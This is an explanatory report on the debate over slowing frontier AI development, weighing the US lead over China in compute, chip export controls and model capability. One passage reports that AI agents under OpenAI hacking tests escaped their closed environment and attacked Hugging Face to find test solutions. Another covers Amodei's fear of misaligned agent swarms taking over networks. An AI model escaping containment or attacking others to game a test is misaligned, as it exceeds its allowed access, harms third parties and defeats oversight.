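# Can American AI labs afford to slow down? What the US lead in models and computing power buys

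## What does it mean to pace the frontier, and why would a national lead matter?

Pacing the frontier means deliberately slowing the growth of the most capable AI systems, without stopping it, so that work on their safety can keep up. In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly supported the idea. Chinese companies build similar but somewhat less capable systems, and no agreement requires them to slow down when the Americans do. The debate over pacing therefore quickly turned to how far ahead the United States is and how much of that lead it would lose by slowing down.

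### Models, chips and companies

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer's computers adjust during training until the model can write text, write code or carry out longer tasks. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago no longer counts as one. The American companies at the frontier are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google through its DeepMind laboratory, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch them.

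The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Some are small. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. Chinese developers also release many of their models with open weights, which means anyone may download and run them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, which businesses can adapt on their own machines without depending on a closed service.

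All of these companies depend on compute, the processing power of AI chips. Developers use it to train models, to run experiments that show them how to train better, and to serve customers. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge amount of general text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, the developer trains it on narrower tasks such as programming, often by rewarding it for correct results. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. If that is roughly right, a rule that limited only the big pre-training runs would leave most of a lab's work unrestricted.

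In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research institute Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that as models become useful in AI research, more chips can run more AI systems doing research, as well as more experiments. Once a model is finished, the same chips determine how many copies of it can work in the economy or the military. A country with more compute can therefore improve its models faster and also put more of them to work. These advantages are separate, so the country could give up some of its advantage in development speed without losing any of its advantage in deployment.

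### What pacing is, and what it isn't

The word is recent. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, credits one of them, Jasmine Wang, with coining it. People have since used it to mean slightly different things.

Parrack's definition is the easiest to work with. By pacing he means running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs may spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. A lab under such a cap can still sell and improve its products, but it has fewer chips for making the next model. Tim Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, focus more narrowly on slowing progress towards fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes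 pacing by its purpose. He says companies should take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so.

A lab that finished its safety checks quickly could meet Amodei's description while working at nearly full speed, whereas Parrack's cap would slow it no matter how safe its models were. The cap is easier to work with when considering the national lead, because it includes a quantity.

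A pause is a stronger measure than pacing because it temporarily stops the development of more capable models. A halt stops it with no date for resuming. Some researchers want a pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek a deal with China. Amodei disagrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026, called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable".

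Delaying a model's release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, though it is easily confused with pacing. Suppose a lab finishes a model in March and, for safety testing, keeps it from customers until September. Its own staff can use the model from March onwards, including to build the successor, so the frontier inside the company moves as fast as before. Fist and Khan note that companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes the two measures for this reason. A delay still matters for the US lead over China because it changes which models are available to customers and to competitors who learn from released models.

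### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society may need the option to slow down, but every company and country is under competitive pressure not to do so alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

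The signatories want a way to slow AI development, but the letter doesn't specify when to use it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses the distinction between having the means to slow down and deciding when to do so, and thinks it explains why so many people could sign. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Mowshowitz also cites an early count by Andrew Trask, who took headcounts from LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with xAI conspicuously missing.

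The signatures are good evidence that senior people inside the labs take the possibility of a sudden acceleration seriously, but weaker evidence for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, a signatory at Google, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the pacing mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

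Earlier the same month, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, as reported by The Decoder, the agents had concluded that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went beyond the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It hurt no one and cost little, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked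 computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This worry is best treated as an informed insider's guess.

He also says he thought a slowdown was pointless in 2023, when others first proposed one, because the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own in any coherent way. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the faults that researchers need to study. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

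His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The Indian Express gives the practical details: desks in the office, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
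2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so this step needs government help; The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the help as an antitrust waiver.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all. Amodei sets out four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

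Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay within days. President Trump did not, and neither did the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which Alberto quotes as viewing it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the limits he recommends on chip sales to China would handicap its Chinese competitors.

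### The claim about the lead

The United States loses little ground by taking the first step but could lose a good deal by taking the second. Amodei describes a limit on the second step in a passage that Qian quotes: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". He means their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). If American companies slow by more than that lead, he continues, CCP-associated projects that are not pacing will pull ahead. He concludes that democracies should keep the lead "as large as possible", because it gives them room to pace.

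The US lead limits how long American labs can slow down before Chinese labs catch up. It is most naturally measured by how many months ago American labs reached the capabilities that Chinese labs have today. If American labs worked at half their former speed and Chinese labs kept to theirs, the lead would shrink by one month every two months.

Amodei calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" in a passage reproduced in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He argues that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's paper on the competition with China adds that authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot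 just stop, but he finds the military argument more asserted than demonstrated, because drones need factories, minerals and trained units as well as software. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the state.

Even if Amodei is right about the danger, the American lead looks too short for the slowdown he wants. He wants an extra year or two, but ChinaTalk, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, puts the Chinese lag at about seven months. He proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling, and protection against theft and unauthorised copying, which by The Indian Express's summary could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at once. That is possible in principle,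 since the controls would slow China while pacing would slow the American labs. But the lead may not widen in time if the dangerous swarm is 6 to 12 months away. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could allow, and so will probably require an agreement with China.

Amodei's ceiling is a sound guide to policy only if several other things are true, the first being that the lead is real and can be measured. Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, since one country can have the best model on mathematics problems while another has more AI at work in factories and vehicles. He thinks the lead that matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is a multi-year lead in compute, and that the few months' lead in research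 matters less. If he is right, counting the months between models understates how much lead the United States could give up.

Pacing also requires that labs can use up their lead gradually. If a month of slower work shortens the lead by at most about a month, labs can slow down, watch what China does and speed up again. This approach fails if the lead can disappear suddenly, and Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of it "overnight" by stealing model weights, copying research secrets, or distilling American models, which means training its own models on their outputs. It also fails if automated research makes progress so fast that a few months decide the outcome.

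Amodei's calculation also assumes that Chinese labs would not speed up. More chips or state support could make them faster just as American labs slowed down, which would use up the lead sooner. But to the extent that Chinese labs advance by learning from American models, a slower frontier would give them less to learn from, and the lead would last longer. ChinaTalk rejects the common intuition that China would continue at roughly its old pace until it took the lead.

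Finally, the American labs have to be able to act together. If one company slowed down alone, its American rivals would keep advancing the frontier, so the US would not use any of its lead. The company would lose customers and researchers, and dangerous models would still arrive at about the same time. The letter's signatories saw this competitive pressure as a reason to bring in the government.

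Even if all of this were true, it would still be unclear how large a lead is enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead so that the country could pace more comfortably, and none of them had a clear answer.

Opponents of pacing argue that if AI settles who holds economic and military power, a country should never deliberately give up any of its lead. They say that China has promised nothing in return, and that a country that misjudges its margin may not get the chance to win it back. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) sides with Trump, who says that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark Kumari also reports.

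## How much of the world's AI compute does the United States control?

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has far more compute than China. Estimates of the ratio range from 3.5:1 to 16:1, and reach 50:1 for newly made chips. They differ mainly because they count different things. American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Many AI chips are in the United States, where the government can regulate them directly. American labs often use chips they don't own. The United States and its allies supply nearly all new advanced chips, so they have a lot of influence over who gets them.

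The Chinese company Tencent, for example, has a deal to rent top AI chips from Oracle, an American cloud company, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and makes podcasts about AI risk. Whether those chips count as American or Chinese depends on whether we count by owner or by user.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

The most detailed public count of who owns AI chips comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, then divides them among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch converts the totals into "H100-equivalents", in which a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's widely used H100 counts as two. Epoch uses the maximum speed in each chip's specifications,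 so the unit ignores differences in memory and software that affect performance in practice.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The five American companies owned about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined.

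That ratio leaves out some chips on both sides. It excludes American owners outside the five, such as xAI. Epoch also does not count chips smuggled into China or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If those chips added 50% to the Chinese total, the ratio would fall to between 9 and 10 to 1.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that gives the United States about 74% of global AI compute capacity. The journal says the United States "controls" this share, which could mean hosting the chips or owning them. The hosted and owned shares could differ because American companies also run data centres abroad and foreign companies can build them in America. Location would matter a great deal if Congress capped the compute that labs may use for new models, because inspectors could enter a data centre in Texas under American law but would need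 another government's consent to enter one in Malaysia.

### What the labs can use

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they work with. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, but they have to share them with the parent's other businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five American developers was using in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

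| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The post *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's working total at about 16 million at that time, so the five labs used a little under 40% of it. Not all of their share went to building new models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers, so a cap on development of the kind Parrack describes would have applied to only about half of OpenAI's compute.

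These figures are also a year old, and the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Epoch's list includes no Chinese labs. The comparison people usually quote comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). As ChinaTalk reports it, the top US labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours uses the same figure to compare the two countries rather than their labs. Parrack puts the US-to-China ratio at about 9 to 1, and the ratio between one leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1.

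These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the five American labs' 6.1 million H100-equivalents are 16 times what the Chinese labs have, then the Chinese labs have about 380,000 in total. But if OpenAI's 1.74 million is 3.5 times what one Chinese counterpart has, that lab alone has about 500,000, which is more than the total. The estimates may refer to different dates, or one may count a whole company where the other counts only its AI lab. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, told TIME of a similar problem in measuring AI progress generally: "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have." The American advantage is large under either estimate, but no policy should depend on its being 16 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

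National totals can also mislead because they don't show how concentrated the compute is. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses an older ratio of 5 to 1, points out that progress depends on how much compute goes into a single project, and that both countries' chips are scattered among many companies. Its forecasters gave China 15% of the world's compute and imagined the government gathering two-thirds of it into one national project. On Epoch's newer figures, there would be less to gather. Chinese companies owned a total of roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as many as Anthropic alone was using.

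Goldman Sachs projects that American cloud companies will make about $1 trillion of capital investments in 2027, roughly eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts. If a dollar bought the same compute in both countries, spending at this ratio would slowly reduce the 14 to 1 ratio in chips towards 8 to 1. But Chinese companies probably get less compute for their money, since they cannot freely buy the best chips.

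The smaller Chinese labs are much further behind in spending. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Chinese labs also have less income to spend. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

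### Who could withhold chips from whom

No country makes advanced AI chips by itself. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines to print the circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast kind that comes mostly from South Korea.

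The US government can forbid Nvidia to sell to China, and it also claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology. It needs the Dutch government's help to stop ASML's sales to China, and has had it since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have banned the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China. Congress has been working on the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, which *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes as a further attempt to restrict rivals' capacity to make chips.

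The United States depends on the same supply chain. If TSMC's factories stopped, for example because of a war over Taiwan, American labs would keep the chips they have but get few new ones. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could also in principle refuse to supply American companies, though they have strong commercial and military reasons not to. Within the United States, cloud companies decide how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic can rent. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google, a direct competitor.

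China can make decent chips with older machines, but not many of them. The best-known figures come from *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, which cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps. According to that analysis, Huawei will produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. This percentage could halve even if Huawei's output grew, for example if Huawei doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own.

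The forecast relies on roadmaps, and Huawei may fall short of its plans or beat them. Epoch AI also warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in practice. Anthropic has an interest here, since it wants tighter controls on chip sales. But 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion, that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a figure that must include chips that American companies design and have manufactured in Taiwan.

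Output is low partly because memory is scarce. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest depend on smuggled memory, slower substitutes or stockpiles that will eventually run out.

Some people rate Chinese hardware more highly. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of speed and data transfer, but they still saw major bottlenecks and did not expect China to jump ahead. Chinese hardware can improve while bottlenecks remain, because a factory that can make a good chip may be unable to mass-produce it.

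### How American chips reach China

Chinese labs don't rely only on chips made in China. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Epoch found that Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, but this doesn't contradict the forecast because Epoch's count excludes smuggled and rented chips.

Some of the American chips reach China legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect China's own chip industry. During 2026 Chinese firms legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards and used them for AI. These cards are made for games and design work and fall just below the limits in the export rules.

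Smuggling is harder to measure because most of the evidence comes from cases that investigators uncover. Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024, with a wide margin of error. Reports from 2025 describe further shipments worth several billion dollars. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In a smaller case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of a made-up brand.

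Epoch AI doubts that China could smuggle in the millions of chips it would need to come significantly closer to the American total. But 100,000 smuggled chips could make a big difference to a single lab. If they were all H100s, they would equal all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

Enforcement seems to work on particular trade routes. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

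Renting has been the largest channel. Companies can train models on chips over a network, and until November 2026 American export law covered the sale of chips but not this remote access. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, where, according to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models.

In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train an AI model there and fly home with it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole in January 2026, by 369 to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

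### The rule of November 2026

The government then acted without waiting for Congress. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

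Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI was using more than two thousand times as much at the end of 2025. The limit is low enough to cover the case of the four engineers in Malaysia, whose 300 servers would have held 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

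A company cannot avoid the limit by renting through a middleman or a foreign subsidiary, because the rule covers indirect access and depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. A lab also cannot train one big model across several small sites, because the limit applies to linked data centres as a group. It could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would be somewhat useful for serving customers but much less useful for training.

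Chips that are already abroad can also fall under the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre operator must get authorisation from BIS if it starts to use them for a Chinese customer above the limit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators who already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

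Enforcement depends heavily on what suppliers find out. They must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, and if the operator won't answer, the government presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence in any case. American companies that report monthly are exempt.

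At the same time, BIS loosened its rules by formally withdrawing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip exports to most of the world but had never been enforced. It also made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could benefit, and inspectors may find it difficult to tell from outside which chips are used to recommend videos and which are used to train a language model.

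Early signs suggest that the restrictions are having an effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also cites Bloomberg on data centres in Asia that now have spare capacity. This would be consistent with the restrictions working, since chips that Chinese labs can no longer rent would stand idle until somebody else rented them.

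It is too early to say how large the effect will be. Companies already renting compute to Chinese labs had not reached their deadline when these reports appeared, so any early loss of access came from operators that pulled out in advance or from earlier enforcement. Labs also delay models for many reasons, and blaming a chip shortage is less embarrassing than admitting that a model is disappointing. The government could still grant licences generously. If the rule holds, however, IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 will be out of date, because it includes rented compute that Chinese labs may be about to lose.

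### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of export controls say that the controls give the United States a few years' advantage but will leave it with a stronger competitor later. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's. Without Nvidia, it has to use Huawei's chips, report their faults and write software for them, and its purchases fund the next generation. Chan told a congressional committee that China was trying to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain in the face of American controls.

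DeepSeek, for example, is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run without CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that most AI developers use, Tom's Hardware reports. Once that work is done, Nvidia will find it harder to win DeepSeek back. Huang has argued for selling China more chips for this reason, to keep its developers on American technology. Those sales would also have earned Nvidia a lot of money.

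Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and its national chip investment fund both predate them. So the controls didn't start the drive for self-sufficiency, but they may still have made it more urgent. Beijing's reaction to the H200 is better evidence for Anthropic's side, because Beijing evidently meant to protect its chipmakers whether or not American chips were available. Selling China more chips might therefore do little to weaken Huawei.

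Chinese companies seem to think they need the American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying them "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. He had an obvious interest in getting the chips, but he had that interest because he did not regard Huawei's as an adequate replacement.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire argues that China increasingly relies on American technology to keep its lag behind the United States at six to eight months. His example is Moonshot's K3, which needs sophisticated chips to run, almost all of them from American firms. Moonshot also charges more for access to K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

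RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) takes a more modest position than either side. Controls cannot keep China out of AI, but they impose burdens that have substantially slowed it, even though American officials often took months to close known loopholes. RAND also observes that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A determined lab can usually gather enough chips to train one good model, but it has more trouble finding enough for the experiments beforehand and for the millions of people who may want to use the model afterwards.

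The critics' argument is stronger over ten years than over two. If China learns to build its own lithography machines and memory, American controls will do little to limit its chip supply, and the controls may have sped this up. But Amodei is asking for an extra year or two, starting soon. Even if Huawei grows very fast from 4% of Nvidia's output, it might not replace in that time what Chinese labs now get from American chips.

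## How far ahead are the best American models?

The United States has a much smaller lead in models than in chips. Epoch AI calculates that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and every frontier model in those years was American. Estimates for 2026 range from about one month to about ten. They vary because researchers use different tests and convert the scores into months differently.

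### Turning scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and most benchmarks cover only a few skills. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistics resemble the methods exam boards use to compare students who took different exams, and the blogger scaling01 explains them in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). For each benchmark, Epoch estimates how capable a model has to be to score 50%, and how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. It then looks for the single score that best predicts all of a model's results.

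DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, has an ECI of 144.6. That falls between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 144.0 in March of that year, and OpenAI's o3, which reached 146.8 in April. DeepSeek was therefore about eight months behind.

Epoch repeats this comparison for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score up to that day and calculates how long ago the best American model was last at that level or below, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model beat it until May 2024.

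Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it suddenly shrinks, so an estimate made just after a Chinese launch will usually be lower than one made just before. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Based on early results, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 155.5, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. K3 was 5.3 months behind counting from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and 4.4 months behind counting from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. But K3's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so that range covers more than three months of progress.

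All these figures are backward-looking gaps, meaning they measure how long ago American models were at the level of today's Chinese ones. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese labs will need to reach today's American level, and it can be longer or shorter. For example, if the best Chinese model scores 8 points below the best American one, and the top American score has risen by 16 points a year, the backward-looking gap is six months. If the top Chinese score rises by only 12 points a year, the forward-looking gap is eight months.

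The forward-looking gap is a forecast, so it is less certain. scaling01 gives Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, an ECI of about 161. If Chinese models keep to their overall trend, they will reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. If Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's trade name) keep to their own trends, they will reach it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the launch. Allowing for error in the trends, the gap could be anything from under seven months to over 14.

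People in the industry have made similar guesses. In June 2026 Musk expected China to match the then-current frontier by early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that he expected to equal Anthropic's Fable 5, then a few weeks old, before the first quarter of 2027.

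Tang had a new model to promote in June, but in January he had warned that the gap might be widening. At the same conference, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because matching an existing model is much easier than overtaking a company that keeps improving.

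### Epoch's figures for 2026

Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models ends in December 2025, but Epoch has newer figures for open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, but that doesn't necessarily mean China's lag has fallen from seven months to four.

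That would be a mistake, because an earlier edition of the open-weight series gave a lag of only three months. The open-weight group also includes American models and leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The four-month figure may also understate the gap, since 8 points is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because models improve in jumps. Epoch probably measures the gap in points from the best closed model, while it counts the months only from the first closed model that was better than the open one.

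Epoch's most recent estimate covers only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to 16 October 2026. Tom's Hardware later described it as the general gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the result does not cover other areas, such as mathematics or ordinary programming. 80,000 Hours put the lag in general capability at six and a half months in late 2026, based on dozens of tests.

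### Rankings that make the gap look smaller

Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Its evidence was that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025. These comparisons come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

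Arena's scores work like chess ratings. If the leading model scores about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and by the chess formula voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Voters can easily judge whether an answer is clear and helpful, but they are less likely to notice that a model would fail at a job lasting several days. If two models answer everyday questions well, the vote will be close no matter how much they differ on harder work.

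A percentage gap also cannot be read as a length of time. DeepSeek-V3.2's ECI was only 5% below that of GPT-5.2, its American contemporary, yet the model was about eight months behind. The same caution applies to Bloomberg Intelligence's finding in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. As the best models approach full marks on a test, they have less room to pull ahead on it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is the product of a particular era.

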